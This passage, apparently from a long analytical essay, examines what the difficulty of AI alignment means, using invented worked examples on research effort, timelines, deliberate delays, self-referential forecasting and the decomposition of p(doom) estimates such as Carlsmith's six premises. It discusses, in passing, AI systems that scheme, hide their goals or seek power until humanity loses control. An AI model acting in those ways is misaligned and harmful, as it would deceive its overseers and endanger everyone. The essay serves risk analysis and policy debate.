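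The total can also change without anyone becoming more competent. Suppose researchers learn that common training methods rarely cause scheming, and the forecaster moves ten points of probability from the hard profile to the easy one. The chance of coping rises from 54.5% to 63.5%, even though neither nature nor the response to each profile has changed.

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" are a simplification, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because a strategy that works for one problem profile may fail for another. Even the ranking of profiles by difficulty can depend on who is trying to solve them. A civilization that is good at interpretability might cope well with AI that hides its goals and badly with AI that learns the wrong goals from faulty feedback, while a civilization with different strengths might find the second problem easier.

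### Difficulty as a fact about the problem

Suppose a large chip factory opens, and dangerous capabilities become likely to arrive two years sooner. S, the chance that alignment succeeds before they arrive, then falls, even though no training method has become more likely to produce scheming and the required work is the same. If S measures difficulty, the factory's opening made alignment harder.

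Philosophers call this kind of change a "mere Cambridge change", meaning that something new becomes true of a thing only because something else has changed. The standard example is Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment Socrates died, even if she had not yet heard the news. On this view, the factory changes alignment only in the way that Socrates' death changed Xanthippe, and the real difficulty lies in the problem profile.

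People already distinguish the difficulty of other problems from the time available to solve them. A question in a mathematics exam doesn't get harder when the school cuts the exam from three hours to two, although fewer students will answer it. Making the same distinction for alignment also makes disagreements easier to settle, because a dispute about chip supply calls for different evidence from a dispute about scheming.

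The main objection is that the required work depends on which AI designs companies build, although the amount each design needs is a fact about the world. Suppose alignment needs 8,000 researcher-years for a design that reasons in readable English, and 30,000 for a slightly cheaper design whose reasoning nobody can read. A thousand researchers working for ten years would do 10,000 researcher-years of work, which is enough to align the first design but not the second.

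Even the factory might affect the problem itself. Cheaper chips could make a new training method affordable, and if that method produces systems that are harder to align, alignment will take more work. The factory's opening would then cause more than a Cambridge change, meaning a change only in how the problem relates to other things.

A defender can reply that the difficulty of alignment is the complete list of designs, with the work each would require. Such a list would be a fact about the world, but it doesn't give a single answer to how hard alignment is until someone specifies which design people will use.

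### Difficulty relative to the solvers

A thirty-metre cliff may be routine for an experienced climber with a rope and impossible for a tourist in sandals. If a storm is ten minutes away, it may be impossible for both. Someone who asks how hard the climb is usually wants to know whether a particular person can do it with the equipment and time available, so an answer has to specify all three.

This answer suits alignment because the solvers are changing, as AI agents take over some of the research. The human researchers could change too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of a plan to delay superintelligence wanted to use a longer delay to raise human intelligence and leave the hardest decisions to smarter people. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence that much was almost impossible within thirty years.

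Relative difficulty is still a matter of fact, just as it is a fact whether a particular climber would reach the top with a particular rope. But under this measure, too many things count as changes in difficulty. If a government doubles the research budget, alignment becomes easier as soon as the new researchers start work, before they have discovered anything. Two people who agree on every technical question would also have to disagree about how hard alignment is if one expected chips to be cheaper than the other did.

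Climbers grade routes assuming reasonable conditions, so a route's grade stays the same when it rains, and climbers can compare two routes without specifying who is climbing. We could grade alignment similarly, for instance by the chance that a thousand competent researchers would solve it in twenty years. But there is no good reason to choose that combination over five thousand researchers and ten years, and someone deciding on a budget would want to see both.

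### A fixed function and a chosen point

The third answer keeps all the combinations of effort and arrival time. The chance of success for each combination is a fact about the world, and people choose which combination they end up with. When the chip factory opens, we move to a row of the table with less time, but the numbers in the table stay the same. A bigger research budget moves us to another column.

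This explains what is right about the other two answers. Something stays fixed when the factory opens, and calling a problem "hard" is incomplete without specifying who is solving it and by when. It also allows people to agree on the table while disagreeing about where we are in it.

Two inputs don't fully determine the chance of success, though. In the example with two designs, the chance after ten years at 1,000 researcher-years a year is 1 for the readable design and 0 for the other, so the choice of design has to be a third input. A complete function would also include the quality of the researchers and the order in which they do the work.

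A second objection is that the probabilities depend on what people know as well as on the world. A particular problem profile and a full description of what people do would usually determine whether researchers finish in time. A fraction such as 1/3 appears in the table mostly because the forecaster doesn't know which profile is the real one, so a single discovery could change every number.

If forecasters include the choice of design and treat the probabilities as credences, the third answer is the most useful, because it shows which disagreements evidence about AI could settle. Amodei's statement that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is a good test case, because it implies that some part of the table has a very high chance of success and that people can reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more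 than he argues for it. The complaint matters because people can choose how careful to be, but not how much that care reduces the risk. Lifland agrees that choices matter but thinks a very small risk would take many years of slowdown, so he and Amodei disagree about how the chance of success depends on choices, as well as about what to do.

### Estimates for different choices

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% with strong international cooperation (Plan A) to 75% with almost no effort (Plan E), which shows how much one forecaster's number can depend on choices. The odds of a takeover are about forty times as high under Plan E as under Plan A.

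If moving from Plan E to Plan A never turns a success into a failure, these two figures divide the possibilities into three groups. There is a 25% chance that people avoid a takeover even if they hardly try, a 7% chance that they fail even with ten years and a great deal of cooperation, and a 68% chance that the outcome depends on what they do. A single S from the same forecaster would hide a similar division, although the risk of takeover isn't 1 − S, because a developer can ignore a known solution.

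Time and effort both shrink from Plan A to Plan D, though not evenly. From Plan A to Plan C, the clearest change is in time, and the leading company in Plan C still uses its lead to work on safety before handing the work over to AI. Effort falls sharply in Plan D, where a small team gets limited computing power and very little support from its company. To separate the effects of time and effort, a forecaster would also need to estimate a mixed case, such as a ten-year delay in which only a small, poorly supported team works on safety.

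A small improvement in a likely situation can reduce the total risk by more than a large improvement in an unlikely one, so the plan with the lowest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Greenblatt favors advancing Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a "minimal-dignity" future in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. In this future, the fields working on misaligned AI don't grow in size or influence, and they make no very surprising discoveries. Karnofsky still saw a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover, but he added that this was obviously not good enough.

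His reason was uncertainty about the problem profile. He found it plausible that aligning the first roughly human-level AIs would be trivial, but also that it would be "fiendishly hard". If developers gave such an AI few chances to do well by deceiving its supervisors, it might simply learn to do what the developers intended. Aligned AIs could then help people contain the dangerous ones.

Karnofsky therefore preferred a "playbook", in which each measure helps somewhat even if people neglect the others, to a plan, which makes sense when people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several unusual things. He thought the chance of success was already above zero at low effort and rose gradually as effort increased. Many people disagreed because they thought the chance at low effort was so small that only a plan offered any hope.

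One strategy in the playbook was a successful and careful AI company. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic and owned equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. His scenario is now mostly of historical interest, since the field has grown and AI agents do some of its research.

### Moving the deadline on purpose

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a world in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

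In the earlier worked example, where researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of useful work a year and S is 1/3, adding ten years to each arrival time raises S to 5/9, and adding twenty-five years raises it to 2/3. Further delay does not raise S until researchers have had a hundred years, because the hardest version of the problem needs 100,000 researcher-years.

A Lightcone staff member who worked on the scenario prefers either a delay of more than 25 years or a variant that relies mainly on restricting computing power, which might provide 15–30 years by itself. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suspected that people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, the difference between 2030 and 2040 would hardly matter unless people used the extra time to make a longer delay possible.

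A treaty may also fail to hold. Another commenter argued that limits on data centers would not be enough, because researchers could publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The scenario tries to slow algorithmic progress, but the commenter also wanted penalties for spreading new ideas. An author worried that such penalties would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Even with such secrecy, if the US and China both learned of a very efficient method, each could run it without the other knowing.

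Anthropic provides a real but much smaller case of delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

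The AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model for AI research. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

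| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
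| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. None of these measures adds close to the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

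In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe response is to stop the car. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, partly because it lets a company practice a technique it may later need to use for longer.

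In the worked example, three days are worth about eight researcher-years, far too little to change S. But the six weeks could reduce risk even if the deadline hardly moves, provided Anthropic uses them to make the next model better aligned and harder to steal. In a comment on the announcement, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which adds effort rather than time. Another commenter wondered whether the company had reached a natural break between training runs. If it had, the delay would have required little sacrifice and would be weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait.

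### If nobody proceeds until alignment is solved

In the extreme case, deliberate delay makes S independent of how hard alignment is. Suppose every developer obeys a rule against building AI with dangerous capabilities until researchers have solved alignment. The solution then always comes first, so S is 1 whether the problem is easy or extremely hard.

The difficulty appears in the waiting time instead. With the required work from the worked example, developers would have to wait 4.5, 18 or 100 years, or about 41 years on average. If alignment is impossible, they would have to wait forever. If S had a cut-off date in 2100, the calculation would exclude the hardest version, because dangerous capabilities wouldn't arrive by then. S would still be 1, and the difficulty would show up as a lower chance of getting the technology this century.

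Difficulty matters again once the rule can fail. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks it, the rule has a 91% chance of lasting 4.5 years, a 70% chance of lasting 18 years, and a 13% chance of lasting 100 years. S is the average of the three chances, or 58%. A harder problem lowers S because people have to keep the rule for longer.

Somebody also has to judge when the problem is solved. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) examines a rule that would let a company deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it is safe. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. If they approved a false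 solution one time in five, S couldn't exceed 80% even if every company obeyed them.

Westover's other main objection is that blocking deployment may come too late. A company that plans to stop just before its AI becomes dangerous needs to know where that point is and how well it can stop. Even if the company has deployed nothing dangerous, thieves can still steal its algorithms.

Lifland wants to get as close to the limiting case as possible. He would pause AI research soon, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as he could without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland would wait for high confidence that AI is safe, while Amodei would continue unless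 he lost confidence that safety is achievable.

### The costs of restraint

A policy can raise S and still make the world worse. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, supports building the ability to slow AI development and thinks a wiser civilization would use it a great deal. He worries most about two side effects. An international agreement could concentrate power, because somebody has to control who develops AI, especially if the agreement allows some development to continue for safety research. Restraint could also give an advantage to authoritarian governments that continue developing AI.

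Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, and people who die in the meantime will miss them. A badly designed slowdown might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. It could also build up an "overhang" of unused progress that leaves society little time to adapt when the restrictions end.

S includes none of these drawbacks, except where an overhang or a backlash leads to a faster race later. Because of them, Carlsmith accepts that restraint could be the wrong choice even when a significant risk of misalignment remains. That is reasonable, but the strength of the argument depends on the size of the risk. The danger of a powerful AI authority may outweigh a reduction in takeover risk from 3% to 2%, but it is much harder to argue that it outweighs a reduction from 75% to 7%, the full range of Greenblatt's estimates. Carlsmith also rejects the idea that safety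 researchers should abandon technical work and campaign almost entirely for restraint, because he thinks learning to make AI safe is worthwhile even if alignment is hard.

### Rivals and the limits of choice

No single person or group chooses the point on the function, although the third answer depends on people choosing it. Carlsmith notes that there are limits to what any given "we" can control. A company can choose its own safety budget, but the arrival time also depends on its competitors.

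Carlsmith thinks this race may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. You have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds forty percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which it is stable for both sides to go slowly and also stable for both to rush.

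The result depends on how each side regards the other. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at r. Suppose also that if both go slowly, the outcome is worth the midpoint, (1 + r) / 2. When the rival is going slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1, and going slowly too is worth 0.9 × (1 + r) / 2. Going slowly is then better if r is above about 0.11, so a government would prefer to rush only if it regarded its rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction.

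The difficulty of alignment also affects this choice. If the risk remained 30% even when both sides went slowly, r would have to be above about 0.43. Cooperation is less attractive when the problem is harder, in the sense that extra time reduces the risk less, so the competence profile depends partly on the problem profile. Beliefs can also discourage cooperation, since, as Carlsmith points out, a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless and may not even want an agreement.

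A company that is ahead can slow down without an agreement, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as its lead lasts. By Amodei's figures, such a lead is a few months over other US companies and rarely more than 6–12 months over Chinese ones. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare when it matters.

A company can also drop out of the race altogether. Dearnaley explains why Anthropic might refuse to. Anthropic might put the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if it develops AI quickly itself, and only about 60% if a competitor does. By those estimates, dropping out alone would lower the chance by about 20 percentage points. The argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is much safer than its competitors, and each competitor may believe the same about itself.

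Governments can do more to slow AI development than individual companies can. Carlsmith is relatively optimistic that regulation could slow all the companies within one country, though he is still pessimistic in absolute terms. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. An American slowdown could therefore last somewhat longer than the current American lead suggests, but a ten-year delay would still need China's agreement.

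## Forecasting an outcome that depends on our own decisions

Any S is partly a forecast of what companies, governments and researchers will do, and some of those people read the forecast. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, raises this problem for p(doom) in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He calls it a "badly misleading" concept because people can make choices that render doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, ignoring that their own choices could change the outcome.

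Nielsen grew up worrying about the ozone hole, which was later largely fixed by an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In the early 1980s, anyone estimating the probability of an ozone disaster would have been guessing, in large part, whether governments would agree to act.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment that people can sensibly assign a probability to something they can affect. For example, they ask whether their side will win a war or whether a new coronavirus will overwhelm the hospitals, and both depend hugely on human choices. He also thought a lot of harm came from people whose p(doom) was too low, such as employees of AI companies who assume things will probably be fine and don't want to cause trouble.

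Kokotajlo is right that such a credence makes sense, but its usefulness depends on who is using it. A family deciding whether to flee a border town needs to know the chance of defeat. A general choosing between two battle plans needs to know the chance of victory under each, and gets little help from an average that already includes a guess about which plan the general will choose. Another commenter gave a 7% chance that any humans will be alive in a hundred years, and 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. Together, the two figures show how much the commenter thinks survival depends on what people do, while the 7% alone sounds fatalistic.

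### Can people forecast their own choices?

Philosophers have a related dispute about individuals. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi argues, mainly by appeal to betting, that people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options.

Suppose a woman can drive to work or take the train, and she prefers the train. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes it. She should buy the bet at any price below $100, because even at $99 she can take the train and gain a dollar. If her probabilities are the rates at which she would bet, as Levi assumes, she must be certain that she will take the train. But Levi thinks an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing, so driving is no longer an option and she has nothing left to decide. He avoids this result by denying that she should have a probability for her choice.

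Alan Hájek answers Levi in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that betting rates don't measure belief when the bet affects its own outcome. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, because he might lie awake worrying. He also points out that people can be certain they will choose rationally before they know which choice is rational, and that they deliberate to find out. He adds that someone who is certain they won't order the white wine is still able to order it.

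Hájek's reply defeats the betting argument, but Levi also argues, as does the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that probabilities for one's own options don't help in choosing between them. The woman can compare the cost and comfort of each journey, and learning that she takes the train 90% of the time gives her no further reason to take it. Hájek responds that some decision theories do use such probabilities, including one that treats deliberation as a process of revising them until they settle. For most practical decisions, though, Spohn and Levi seem right that the forecast adds little, even if it makes sense to have one.

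Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes a middle position, using an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. One person has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking about training for a marathon. Another is sure to train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her 30% like lottery odds, because whether she trains is up to her. Her record is still useful, since it might persuade her to find a training partner.

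If S is 30%, part of the 70% chance of failure may come from technical facts that nobody can change, like the lottery, and part from a tendency to neglect safety, like the first runner's record. A government that treats the whole 70% as bad luck makes the mistake Vavova describes.

### From one person to many

Levi's claim covers only options that the decision maker controls. Nobody controls humanity's total safety effort, so even on his view almost anyone can assign probabilities to it. In the earlier worked example, doubling the useful work raised S by 22 percentage points. If the gains came smoothly, adding one researcher to a field of a thousand would raise S by about 0.03 points, so a researcher could leave their own career choice out of the forecast with almost no loss of accuracy. The head of a leading AI company or a large government can't leave out their own choices so easily.

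Groups can also deliberate. Hájek notes that people often attribute beliefs and decisions to groups, and he finds Levi's thesis especially implausible for them. While a cabinet is still debating a safety budget, its analysts could use past votes to estimate the chance that the ministers will approve it. But the ministers shouldn't vote against the budget just because the analysts expect them to.

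A group can also be trapped by its own forecasts in a way that a single person can't. Suppose each of a hundred countries would pay for safety research if it expected at least sixty others to pay. If each expects the others to refuse, nobody pays and all hundred forecasts are correct. No country has mistaken its own choice for a fact of nature, but together they have come very close to treating their joint choice as one. Nielsen's worry about fatalism therefore applies to groups even if Levi is wrong about individuals.

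### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case of planning around one's own failings comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

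The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), which traces the original version of the case to the philosopher Holly Smith, describes two answers. Actualists think he should decline because of what he would actually do after accepting. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, and he could write the review if he chose to.

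Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Procrastinate ought to decline the review, but also that he ought to accept and then write it. He cannot both decline and accept, but they reply that if he did accept and write it, he would no longer have a duty to decline, because it would no longer be true that he would fail to write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this reply doesn't work when his failure is only very likely, because accepting was still a bad risk even if he then writes the review against the odds.

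Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the value of each outcome. If his review is worth 100, a replacement's is worth 60 and no review is worth 0, he should accept only if the chance that he will write it is above 60%.

Governments can face the same choice. Suppose a government can let a company build an enormous data centre now, promising to run a ten-year safety programme afterwards. S is 50% if it approves the data centre and runs the programme properly, 10% if it approves the data centre but neglects the programme, and 30% if it refuses the data centre. Approval gives the higher S only if the government is more than 50% likely to follow through. If it has kept one in five such promises, approval gives an S of 18%, so an actualist would refuse, while a possibilist would approve because the government could keep its promise.

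An outside adviser who can't affect the later neglect should treat it as a fact and recommend that the government refuse the data centre. But if the government cites its own unreliability as a reason not to try, it is using a fault as an excuse. It may also have a better option, such as putting the programme's whole budget into an independent fund before it approves anything. It still shouldn't approve the data centre and hope to behave better than usual. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly argues that people can sometimes use predictions of their own choices in deciding what to do, even though they are responsible for those choices.

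The two attitudes to neglect lead to different values of S. Here is another invented example:

| Future safety effort | Chance that people make this effort | Chance of success if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 70% | 10% |
| Moderate effort | 20% | 35% |
| Best available effort | 10% | 60% |

Someone who treats neglect as a fact to plan around would average over the rows and get an S of 20%, while someone who treats it as an option to reject would use only the last row, which gives 60%. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a similar point from Jackson and Pargetter, that the choice of which options to compare "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to".

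The 60% also depends on who is making the best effort, so anyone who reports such a figure should describe the effort it assumes, as Greenblatt does for each of his plans.

### When a published forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a forecaster publishes the 20% estimate from this example, and it alarms governments into spending more on safety. The chance of neglect falls from 70% to 20%, the other two levels of effort become 40% likely each, and S rises to 40%. The forecast was correct until the forecaster published it, which makes it self-defeating, but publishing it was probably the most useful thing the forecaster could have done.

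A forecast can also make itself true. The sociologist Robert Merton described a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true, a definition quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024). If the forecaster had wrongly published 10% and everyone had given up, neglect would have become certain and S would have been 10%.

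Nielsen fears that p(doom) encourages resignation, while Kokotajlo expects higher estimates of the risk to make people more careful. Both could be right, since different readers may react differently.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that no economic forecast could stay correct once people had read it, because an authoritative forecast would change the behaviour it was meant to predict (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist. The forecaster has to find a number that will be right after people respond to it.

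In the example, publishing 20% raises S to 40%. Suppose the response is gradual, so that every two points added to the published figure take one point off S. If the forecaster then publishes 40%, people relax a little and S falls to 30%. Publishing 30% raises it to 35%, and further revisions settle at one third. At that point the forecast and the outcome agree:

p = 50% − p/2, so p = 33⅓%

At least one forecast will be correct once published if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in S, the chance of success. Let R(p) be the value of S after someone publishes the forecast p. R(0%) can't be below 0%, and R(100%) can't be above 100%, so R(p) must equal p at some point as p rises from 0% to 100%.

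But real responses may have jumps. Suppose governments launch an emergency programme only if the published S is below 30%, and the programme raises S from 20% to 40%. Any forecast below 30% makes S 40%, and any forecast of 30% or more leaves it at 20%, so no published forecast is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the 1954 result rarely applies, because real social responses aren't continuous.

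This problem is less serious for S than it looks, because S is a credence and forecasters rarely know exactly where a government's threshold is. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 40%. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the programme has an even chance of going ahead. S is then halfway between 20% and 40%, so the published 30% is correct.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. Imagine that publishing 10% would make everyone give up, making S 10%, while publishing 40% would encourage enough work to make S 40%. Forecasters often receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The expected penalty is 0.09 for the first forecast (0.1 × 0.9) and 0.24 for the second (0.4 × 0.6). A forecaster who cared only about the penalty would publish 10%, making the chance of failure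 90% instead of 60%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) starts from the principle that experts shouldn't use predictions to manipulate the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence "steering", as opposed to learning.

A forecaster can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the chance of success for each level of effort, because readers who respond by working harder don't change those figures. The figures would need revising only if publication also changed something else, for instance by drawing better researchers into the field.

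### Which number to use

A bystander who can't affect the outcome should use the forecast. For example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs to allow for the neglect that will probably happen, even if it could be avoided. A public and influential forecast should also allow for how people will respond to it.

A funder needs to know how much each grant would change S. Suppose three grants cost the same, and the chances in the table apply. The first pays for a cheap safety method that even careless companies would use, and raises the chance of success under neglect from 10% to 12%. This adds 1.4 points to S, because neglect is 70% likely. The second raises the chance of success under the best effort from 60% to 66%, which adds 0.6 points. The third pays for a campaign that makes neglect five points less likely and the best effort five points more likely, which adds 2.5 points.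 A funder who considered only the chance of success under the best effort would choose the second grant, which adds the least to S.

A government choosing a policy should compare S across the policies it could actually carry out. It needs to predict how rivals will respond and whether its successors will keep its promises, but it doesn't need a probability for its own decision. The government's emergency planners, who have no say in the policy, are bystanders and should use the forecast, because they have to prepare for whatever the government does.

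## Taking p(doom) estimates apart

A p(doom) estimate depends on S and on how likely a catastrophe is with and without a solution to alignment. Most estimates also only cover the period up to a set year, such as 2070 or 2100, and dangerous capabilities may arrive after that.

### The full calculation

For each possible arrival time t, a forecaster needs four numbers: the probability that dangerous capabilities arrive then, the chance that alignment is still unsolved, the chance of a catastrophe by the horizon if it is unsolved, and the chance of one if it is solved. The total is

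P(catastrophe) = Σ P(T = t) × [P(unsolved | t) × P(catastrophe | unsolved, t) + P(solved | t) × P(catastrophe | solved, t)]

summed over the arrival times before the horizon.

The earlier worked example assumes 1,000 researcher-years of work each year, equally likely requirements of 4,500, 18,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, and the arrival of dangerous capabilities in 4, 10 or 25 years. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 60% if alignment is unsolved and 9% if it is solved.

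| Arrival time | Probability | Chance alignment is unsolved | Risk from unsolved cases | Risk from solved cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1/3 | 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 years | 1/3 | 2/3 | 13.3% | 1% | 14.3% |
| 25 years | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.7% | 2% | 8.7% |
| All | 1 | 2/3 | 40% | 3% | 43% |

With a horizon of 12 years, only the first two rows count and p(doom) is about 34%. That assumes a catastrophe would follow soon after dangerous capabilities arrive. If they arrive in year 10, a slower catastrophe might not happen until after the horizon, so the 60% in that row would have to be lower.

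The table also shows how much S matters. Raising S by ten percentage points moves a tenth of the probability from cases with a 60% risk to cases with a 9% risk, which lowers p(doom) by about five points. For someone who thinks the two risks are 5% and 1%, the same improvement lowers p(doom) by only 0.4 points.

### Why the averages can't simply be multiplied

A tempting shortcut is to multiply the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive before the horizon by the overall chance of failing to solve alignment. With a 12-year horizon, both are 2/3 in the example, so the product is 4/9. The correct chance that dangerous capabilities arrive within 12 years with alignment unsolved is

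1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9

The shortcut is too low because the overall failure rate includes cases outside the horizon, where researchers have 25 years and usually succeed. When dangerous capabilities arrive within 12 years, researchers fail five times out of six, so the correct figure is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. At a 60% risk, the shortcut understates p(doom) by almost seven percentage points.

If early arrivals tended to coincide with much easier problems, the shortcut could be too high instead. Suppose the failure rates were 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the three arrival times. The shortcut would still give 4/9, but the correct answer would be 1/3.

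The same mistake can happen with the risk if alignment is unsolved, even without a horizon. Governments might have better ways to contain a misaligned AI in 25 years than in four. Suppose the risk is 90%, 60% and 30% for the three arrival times. It still averages 60%, but the unsolved cases contribute 47 percentage points to p(doom) instead of 40, because the risk is highest when the chance of failure is highest.

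### Splitting a disagreement into parts

When two people have different p(doom) estimates, there may be no single answer to how much of the gap comes from timelines and how much from the difficulty of alignment.

Suppose Alice holds the beliefs in the worked example, so her S is 1/3. Bob thinks that each version of the problem needs half as much work, and expects dangerous capabilities in 8, 20 or 45 years. His S is 5/9. Here is S for every combination of their views:

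| | Alice's timeline | Bob's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's required work | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Bob's required work | 5/9 | 5/9 |

The order in which Alice adopts Bob's views affects which one seems to explain their disagreement. If she adopts his timeline first, her S rises to 5/9 and adopting his view of the required work then changes nothing, so timelines seem to explain the whole disagreement. If she starts with his view of the required work, that seems to explain all of it instead.

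One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Each input explains the whole gap in one order and none of it in the other, so each gets half the credit. The rule treats the inputs alike, but it is a convention, and the result depends on how people list the inputs. Suppose Bob's later timeline comes from separate beliefs about chips and algorithms, and Alice's S doesn't change if she adopts only one of them. The three inputs now have six possible orders, and the required work gets the credit in four of them. The share due to timelines therefore falls from a half to a third, although neither Alice's nor Bob's beliefs have changed.

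The four figures in the table are more useful than either split. They show that Bob can bring Alice to his estimate by persuading her on one point, while Alice has to persuade Bob on both.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to build a p(doom) from parts is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

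| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
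| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He had very little confidence in this number. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's third premise comes closest to S, but it concerns relative difficulty. It could be true even if researchers learn to align these systems in time, because an aligned system might still cost ten times as much to build as a misaligned one that looks just as good. It could also be false even if nobody knows how to align the systems, because the misaligned ones might behave so badly in tests that no company wants to deploy them. So the 60% chance that the premise is false isn't an estimate of S.

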